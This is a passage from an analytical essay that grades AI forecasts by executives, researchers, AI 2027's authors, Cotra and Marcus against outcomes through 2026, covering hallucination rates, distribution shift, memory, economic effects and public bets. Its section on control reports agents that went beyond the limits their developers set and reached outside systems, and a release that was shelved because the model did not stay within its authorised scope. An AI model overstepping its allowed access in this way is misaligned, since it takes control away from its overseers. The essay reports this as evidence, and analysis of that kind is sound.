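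His more ambitious forecast that evening was that within "two years, three years, maybe four years" models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people do remotely. He said he was 70 or 80% confident, so if March 2029 passes without such models, his Brier score will be between 0.49 and 0.64. In February 2026 he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, plus or minus a year or two, which is a large margin for a forecast of two to four years. He added that he wasn't sure he would have predicted the particular direction that coding took.

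### Altman on agents, Aschenbrenner on 2027

TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) misread Altman's *Reflections* (2025) by combining two statements. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build general intelligence, but gave no date. His next sentence, about 2025, said only that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Reporters made a similar mistake with LeCun's statements at Davos.

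Since Altman wrote "may", no outcome could have refuted him. If his statement is read as a plain forecast, the first half came true in programming, where Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025. General-purpose agents that book trips or order food struggled to find users. The second half, about company output, is harder to support. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Altman named no measure of company output, so the second half cannot be scored.

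In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman predicted that 2026 would "likely" bring systems capable of novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to do real-world tasks. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 bears out the first prediction, and the second is still open.

By July 2026 Sam Altman was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point where machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who objected that AI systems were not setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. Altman describes a singularity that unfolds gradually while daily life goes on as normal, so it's hard to think of an observation that would count against his claim.

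In his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They have done so on exams, but it is unclear whether they have in anything else. He also called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. That forecast is open until the end of 2027, but his assumption that training runs would by then use 100 times GPT-4's computation looks doubtful. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, and the AI 2027 team estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had yet made a substantially larger run, though it stressed that companies disclose too little for anyone to be sure.

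### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company fully automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. They knew each added detail made the whole story less likely, but thought specific hypotheses were worth having.

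The AI 2027 scenario was detailed enough to check against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, overall, events moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
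| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 0.65 figure depends on the averaging method. It is an average across categories, chosen because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Coding time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group published, which contained an error.

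The scenario did worst on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, mostly because its authors revised their estimate of the starting point. METR's trial came out after the scenario, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. One author later gave the same explanation in a reply on Second Thoughts and added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

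At 65% of the expected pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. That moves the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which shifts the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

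The 2026 figures show the same pattern. In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue by 2026, and press reports put both OpenAI and Anthropic above that. At the scenario's pace, models would also succeed on 80% of three-week coding tasks by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra succeeds on 50% of tasks of about one week, so it must be well short of that level.

Kokotajlo had made dated forecasts before, in a 2021 essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had got nearly all of it right. Alexander also worked on AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he lists the mistakes. Kokotajlo predicted that the US would limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-generated propaganda that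 did not come.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra published predictions for five areas on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each area she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Her August 2026 post on the blog, *Hurtling through 2026*, scores the predictions as of August 13.

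| Area | 80% task | August status | 20% task | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours' play | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute short | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
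| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the year's hardest olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra left much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which didn't always agree. Fable guessed that some AI had already organised a party without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable had also finished a Pokémon game in June, in about 50 hours of play, so it was helping to score its own result. That result is public and doesn't depend on Fable's opinion.

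Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December. By August, roughly three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones were done, so she was probably a little too cautious, though ten tasks are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

### Forecasters who expected too little

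In a survey taken in late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most respondents were junior people in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
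| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This group was probably more bullish than almost anyone, yet it expected barely half the actual revenue. It overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench, and flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch guessed that 5 to 10% of the questions were flawed, but in February 2026 an OpenAI audit found tests that could reject correct solutions in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 16% of the whole set. Forecasts of 85 to 88% were therefore close to the highest score an honest solver could get.

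The panels that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited in 2022 did much worse. The superforecasters gave a probability of 7.2% to the result that later occurred on the MMLU exam questions, and 20.1% to the one on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The domain experts gave 25.0% and 43.5%. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on a newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

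### Which way each group missed

| Forecaster | Error on abilities | Error on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Too fast, by at least a year | – |
| Amodei, on code | Too fast, perhaps by a year at Anthropic and more elsewhere | – |
| AI 2027 authors, for 2025 | Too fast; reality moved at about 65% of their pace | Slightly too low |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Too fast on most benchmarks | Too low: $17 billion against $30.5 billion |
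| Cotra, for 2026 so far | Too slow; milestones came 30–50% sooner | Probably too low: $110 billion for three companies, against reports of about $135 billion for two |
| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | Mostly close; 20 points too low on Cybench | Too low by almost half |
| 2022 expert panel | Far too slow | – |

The executives expected progress sooner than it came, while the expert panel expected it later. Executives benefit when investors and recruits believe that general intelligence is near, but AI 2027, written by people who sell no AI system, also predicted progress too early. The forecasts differed partly because the panel predicted scores on tests with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning has helped most, while Musk and Amodei predicted what AI would do in the world at large.

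Accurate short-term forecasts don't settle which long-term forecasts are right. On the survey's 2025 questions, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Some of those who expected them later also expected benchmark scores to rise quickly, but thought the scores meant less.

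## Critics' claims that have largely held up

Critics have been right more often about how language models behave in use than about what they could never do. Five of their complaints about behavior in use are still at least partly true in late 2026: models state falsehoods, do worse on unfamiliar inputs, don't learn on the job, can't be fully controlled, and have changed the economy less than their test scores suggest. Critics usually say that such a fault "persists" or "will continue", which one new example is enough to confirm. It is more useful to ask how large the fault is and whether it is shrinking.

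### Why models make things up

On Christmas Day 2022 Marcus predicted that in GPT-4 "fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced". A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

The best explanation of the problem comes mostly from OpenAI's own staff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none. A model learns that a date usually follows "was born on". If it has never seen a particular person's birthday, it can only spread its probability over 365 dates, and 364 of them are wrong. The general result is

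error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the error rate the model would have if its probabilities were used to sort an even mixture of true and false statements. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ, which is small in a well-trained model, measures how poorly its probabilities match the training text. For spelling, m is close to zero because there are patterns to learn. For birthdays the model has never seen, sorting is little better than tossing a coin, so m is near one half and the model is wrong nearly every time it names a date.

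Two of the same researchers had reached a simpler result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of the share that never appear.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini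 −4, while declining every question would score 0.

Marcus calls hallucination "inherent to the technology". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes it as a result of training and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". OpenAI, which sells these models, has an interest in that conclusion. The paper's theorem supports Marcus on pretraining, but the models that decline to answer more often show that later training can reduce the problem.

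### Rates on the newest tests

The strongest evidence against Marcus comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge released in October. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question. The test's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is a better overall measure. The best net score on the previous version rose from 33 in about April 2026 to 44 after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The October version removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't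 comparable with these.

The leading models also differ in how often they answer wrongly, according to the published October figures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it doesn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon that share, the hallucination rate, is 11%. Its net score is 54, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who can't check the answers would be safer with Carbon, although Fable gets more questions right.

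Hallucination rates are much higher when a model has to write at length and cite its sources. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. A judging program then looked up the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether they supported a sample of the model's claims.

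| Share of claims that failed the check | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four fields | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Research questions: faulty reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Research questions: source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

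For programming, the judge marked whole answers instead of single claims. Web search nearly eliminated faulty references, but the models still often cited real papers for claims the papers don't contain. These rates overstate how often the models make false claims, because a true claim with the wrong source also fails. The researchers also chose obscure subjects because older tests had become too easy. For example, GPT-5 with web search scores about 95% on SimpleQA.

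Within each company's range, the stronger models did better. Without extended reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Much of the problem therefore seems to be shrinking, though slowly.

Language models still recommend software packages that don't exist, and the rate has hardly changed. Programmers often install free packages of code by name, so criminals can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) ran five models about 40,000 times each and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%. Three of the five models tested were small or older, so the largest systems of late 2026 may do better.

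### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The list had 116 entries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*), about 712 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 2,184 on 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

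Vaquill also counted 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. People representing themselves account for more entries than lawyers do. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had hoped in 2023 that publicity about the first case would warn off other professionals.

These counts can't show whether models are getting worse, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If ten times as many lawyers used it and each was half as likely to file an invented case, the list would still grow fivefold. The list does show that invented cases get past people whose job is to check them. Legal research tools that look up real cases have not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

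### Altered and unfamiliar inputs

Marcus says he first warned in 1998 that neural networks do badly on inputs unlike their training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift. The longest record of it comes from planning tests in which researchers replaced meaningful names with random strings. The resulting drop in performance has become much smaller.

| Model | Year of the model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Share of successes lost |
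|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 34% | 2% | 94% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 98% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 68% | 64% | 6% |

The last two models were tested on much harder problems than the first two, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Gemini also recognised some of the renamed puzzles from their structure. Its drop of 14 problems out of 360 is small enough to be partly chance.

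Changing the names in a problem alters it only slightly. Each time the ARC tests changed format, models scored near zero at first, then improved within months. Models seem to fail again on each new kind of problem, but for a shorter time.

Rare facts cause similar trouble. Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented ones but guessed about the real ones. A likely reason is that a real paper leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess.

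*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that language models may invent more law when the user has no lawyer, because such users describe their problems in everyday words and start from common misconceptions. The paper presents this as a plausible assumption and does not measure it. If it is right, legal benchmark scores overstate how well models work for these users, since the questions usually come from people who know the terms.

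### Memory and learning on the job

According to the World Economic Forum transcript, LeCun listed persistent memory among the things language models lack at Davos in January 2025. That November, Marcus quoted an engineer who made a similar complaint, that a model is a "fixed network" which learns nothing from its conversations. Both are right about the model itself, because its weights don't change while people use it and anything a user tells it is only part of its input.

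Products now work around this. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, because software stores the text and later puts the relevant parts into the model's input. Programming agents do much the same with files of project notes.

The strongest evidence that this can work is that GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI's software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. However, each game is short compared with a job.

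Stored text has limits that a person's memory doesn't have. Someone who reads and writes 20,000 words a day handles about 4.6 million words in a working year, or roughly six million tokens, while most leading models accept at most around one million tokens of input. The software must therefore select what to keep, perhaps months before it is clear what will matter. Stored text can also preserve mistakes. In *HalluHard*, between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. A memory feature could carry such errors from one conversation to the next.

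Learning a skill is harder than recalling a fact. A new employee who has written fifty reports writes the next one differently without looking anything up. Jack Cole's ARC entry trained briefly on each puzzle before answering, which showed that a program can adjust a model's weights during use. Nobody has shown this working over months of ordinary tasks in a product that millions of people share. Companies would also have to keep one user's errors or private information from reaching others.

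LeCun's claim that language models lack persistent memory is true of the models themselves, but not of products that save text and retrieve it later. The gap in recall is closing, but there is little evidence either way on whether these systems can learn skills on the job.

### Control

LeCun also said at Davos that current AI is "not very controllable". Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and hire people to attack it before release, but he said there is "a limit to how well that works" because someone can write an input outside the range of that training. Marcus made a similar prediction in 2022, writing that guardrails would teeter between too weak and too strong.

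In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had gone beyond the limits their developers intended and reached outside systems. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In a milder measurement of control in the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses L points and a right one earns 1, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

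The models declined more often as the penalty rose, so the instruction had some effect. But they still answered far too often at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. They may have understood the instruction but misjudged their own knowledge.

It is hard to say whether control is improving, because the models are also doing much longer tasks. If an agent oversteps its limits once in 10,000 actions on average, about 1% of 100-action tasks will include a violation, compared with 63% of 10,000-action tasks. Developers would have to reduce the violation rate as quickly as tasks get longer to keep the risk per task the same.

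LeCun's claim that language models are "not very controllable" has held up. The stronger claim that they can never be fully controlled remains unresolved, though few complicated systems of any kind would meet that standard.

### Economic effects

In his January 2025 list, Marcus predicted that companies would keep experimenting with AI while large-scale use in real operations stayed "tentative". By November he could cite a McKinsey survey in which two-thirds of companies were still at the pilot stage. He also noted that studies sometimes found productivity gains of 30%, but none near the tenfold gains people had talked about.

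In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, even though many more large companies were expanding their use of AI agents.

Software is the clearest case because both the work and the product are recorded. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

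A gap like this can arise because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If only the coding becomes 2.8 times faster, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the old time, and the team can release 30% more. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Downloads are a harder test, because people don't install more software just because more exists.

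The best evidence against Marcus, who thought in late 2025 that Census Bureau data already showed demand tapering off, is that demand has kept growing. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months on a consistent Census question, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenue has since grown several times over. Customers evidently find the tools worth paying for even though the effect on their profits is small or slow to appear. Economic effects do lag behind ability, as critics said, but this may be the ordinary delay while firms reorganise around a new technology. Establishing that would take several more years of data.

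### When "persists" could be shown false

No test can show that a model never makes an error, because even a perfect score only puts an upper limit on the error rate. So a claim that a fault persists can be refuted only if someone first sets a threshold for how rare the fault must become. The thresholds below are suggestions, and critics may prefer others.

| Claim | A result that would refute it |
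|---|---|
| False statements persist | Fewer than 1 claim in 100 fails a source check on obscure subjects, and the model still answers at least 80% of the questions |
| Unfamiliar inputs cause a drop | On several new kinds of problem, a model does as well on its first attempt as it does on familiar kinds of equal difficulty for people |
| Models don't learn on the job | Over six months in one job, a model's error rate falls as much as a new employee's, with no retraining by the developer |
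| Models can't be controlled | Outside testers find no violation of the model's limits in 30,000 long tasks, which puts the rate below about 1 in 10,000 |
| Economic effects lag | For two years running, the share of firms reporting higher profits from AI grows as fast as the share using it widely |

The test for false statements needs its second condition because a model that declines every question makes no errors. On the October factual test, Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 5% of questions incorrectly and 59% correctly, so it would fail both conditions even on short questions. Nobody has published a test like the one for learning on the job.

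### Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025

On 1 January 2025 Marcus published 25 predictions for the year and sorted them into high, medium and low confidence. He gave no probabilities, so Brier scores can't be calculated, but the groups can be compared. The count below excludes the seventeenth high-confidence item, which only reaffirms three earlier predictions.

| His confidence | Predictions | Right | Partly right or unscorable | Wrong |
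|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The high-confidence predictions did well partly because they were cautious. Nine of the 16 predict that something will "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or OpenAI's habit of showing products long before releasing them. He was also highly confident that few radiologists would lose their jobs to AI and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. But some of the predictions contradicted forecasts by prominent people, above all his prediction that general intelligence would not arrive in 2025, which he aimed at Musk.

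Marcus's two partly right predictions each had a doubtful part. He correctly expected little American regulation. He also thought the world would increasingly look to Europe, but the European Commission proposed postponing parts of its own AI law that November. He expected driverless cars in a modest number of cities, "mainly in the West", but Baidu was running driverless taxis in several Chinese cities.

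His two clear misses were both about money. He wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of the big AI companies started to fall, but by his own figures, OpenAI's rose from a little over $150 billion to $500 billion. In the post with that prediction, he had admitted being "flat out wrong about investors" the year before.

He also expected few companies and even fewer consumers to adopt o3 widely, because of its price. The only public evidence then came from a version that had cost thousands of dollars per ARC puzzle. OpenAI released a much cheaper version in April and cut its price by 80% in June. In August it made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 reasons at length when a question seems to need it. OpenAI has not published how many companies used o3, so his prediction is hard to check, but his reason for it was wrong, and people adopted reasoning models quickly.

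Among his other medium-confidence predictions, Marcus was right that companies would remain tentative about large-scale use and that OpenAI's video generator Sora would still make mistakes about physics. He was also right that American and Chinese models would converge, but European ones didn't catch up. His forecast that neurosymbolic AI would become "much more prominent" can't be scored, because he didn't say how to measure prominence and he counts a language model that runs code as neurosymbolic.

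Both low-confidence predictions came true, on a fair reading. GPT-5 didn't meet his standard of a leap that everyone could agree on. He also thought there might well be a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Claude in a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against only a few.

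## Bets, moved goalposts and disputes over who was right

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus also graded his own predictions for 2025, counting 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. A stricter count gives 14 right and two partly right out of 16. Both counts rest on the same events, but the graders differ on how to score a prediction that was half true.

People make bets partly to avoid moved goalposts, because both sides have to agree on the terms beforehand. Several bets about AI have produced a clear winner, but people then argued about what the win showed.

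### The image bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would master image compositionality within three years. This means putting the right parts in the right relations, so that in a picture of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick is on the fox. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which had just come out, often got this wrong. Alexander expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". Vitor thought that fully solving them was about as hard as building general intelligence.

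Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the five prompts:

1. stained glass: a raven with a key in its beak, perched on the shoulder of a woman in a library
2. oil paint: a cat in a top hat, watched by a man in a factory
3. digital art: a llama that has a bell on its tail and is carrying a child across a desert
4. 3D image: a fox with lipstick on, in the arms of an astronaut in space
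5. pixel art: a cathedral where a farmer is holding a red basketball

The best available model would generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten matched the prompt in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
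| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Staff of Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

Alexander announced victory after three months, and his readers protested. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, then had his professional labellers look at the images. They objected that the llama's bell looked more like a globe and that the basketball was more orange than red, so Alexander agreed to wait. The ball's colour came up again in 2025, though it no longer affected the result. Gwern said he was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

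The terms were easier than they sound. A model that draws each prompt correctly only one time in 15 has about an even chance of getting at least one good image in ten tries, and so about an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did much better, getting all five right on the first try.

Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of a few months was wrong. By his own grading it took more than two years.

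### Marcus's answer to the image bet

Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet. He objected to the word "master", because success on five prompts doesn't show that a model can combine parts correctly in general. He had thought the bet was stupid in 2022, because a company can build training data for any problem that people discuss in public.

He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour.

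The argument about training data is reasonable, though Marcus had no evidence that OpenAI had trained on these prompts. One of his own tests is weak evidence against it, because GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene that wasn't among the bet's prompts. The bettors could easily have settled the matter by giving Gwern five more prompts to keep secret until 2025. If GPT-4o had passed the public prompts and failed the secret ones, Marcus would have been right about the cause.

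Alexander also reported that when he asked GPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven holding a key, it couldn't get the picture quite right. He and Marcus agree that the model fails on requests with many details. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expects models to improve when they can draw a picture in stages and check it. Marcus blames limitations "inherent in LLMs" and predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That prediction is still open, and a fair test, based on his own search, would be whether someone can spend an hour looking and find six mistakes that a teenager would notice.

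### Seven out of seven

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for that year. At the end of the year he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, graded the list at Marcus's request and gave it 3.25 out of 7.

Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described the year better, which helps catch predictions that could hardly have failed. The last column below uses the common scale.

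| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | Refuted |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Split |
| Price wars | 1 | Borne out |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Unscorable |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Borne out |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Unscorable |
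| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Unscorable |

The first prediction, that there would be 7 to 10 models at about GPT-4's level, is the easiest to invert, because the opposite is fewer than 7 or more than 10. Habryka used Epoch AI's estimates of training computation to list 20 such models from 2024, so the opposite fits better. Marcus replied that there were only about two when he wrote, and that people were surprised when he said they would become widespread. He was right that the number would grow, but his estimate was too low. If he meant companies, as his last prediction suggests, he missed by one, because the 20 models came from 11 companies.

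The second prediction is harder to judge because it makes a general claim, that 2024 would bring no massive advance, and adds a specific test in brackets, that GPT-5 wouldn't come out that year. The prediction passed the test, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. This was a bold call, because forecasters in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before 2025, according to a participant in the argument. Habryka ignored the test and disputed the general claim, because he thought reasoning models were obviously a massive advance.

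This zero annoyed Marcus most, and he had a point, because a forecaster who names a specific test should get credit for passing it. But this test relied on a product name, which OpenAI chooses. "Split" seems the fairest verdict, because reasoning models made a massive advance in 2024 but plain language models did not.

The inversion test also depends on who writes the opposite. Habryka's opposite of "modest" corporate adoption was adoption either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. Many possible outcomes lie between "modest" and those two extremes, so the test forced a choice between two poor descriptions. Others in the discussion objected that companies trying AI in 2024 had not necessarily adopted it permanently.

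### Half marks

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them the next year. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The report counts a forecast as a partial hit if it got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as predicting the right event at the wrong size.

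| How a partial hit counts | All 69 forecasts | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As a miss | 48% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| As a hit | 67% | 70% |

The State of AI Report publishes the first two figures for the whole record. The choice of rule matters most for 2025, when half the forecasts were partial hits. That year was the worst in the series if partial hits count as misses, but it ties with 2023 and 2024 if they count as hits.

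Benaich and his colleagues grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. They publish a reason for every verdict and never change the wording or the grade afterwards. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked it a miss in 2019 and kept that grade after chips became central to American export controls in 2022.

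Hit rates are also of little use for comparing forecasters unless their forecasts were equally hard. In most of his high-confidence predictions for 2025, Marcus predicted only that something would continue. The State of AI team tries to pick unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, and points out that a forecaster could score well by predicting nothing unusual. The two records can't be ranked without a probability for each forecast, which the Brier score requires.

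### Two early concessions

In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet against a LessWrong post that gave more than a 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and bet, at even odds, that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026:

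- a score above 80% on every subject of the MMLU exam questions
- a training run of more than 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to buy
- a score above 90% on the MATH contest problems without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at about human speed
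- a Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid, although when Barnett conceded, the bet had almost three years left and nobody had yet shown that two of the events had happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but the terms required more than 80% on each of the 57 subjects.

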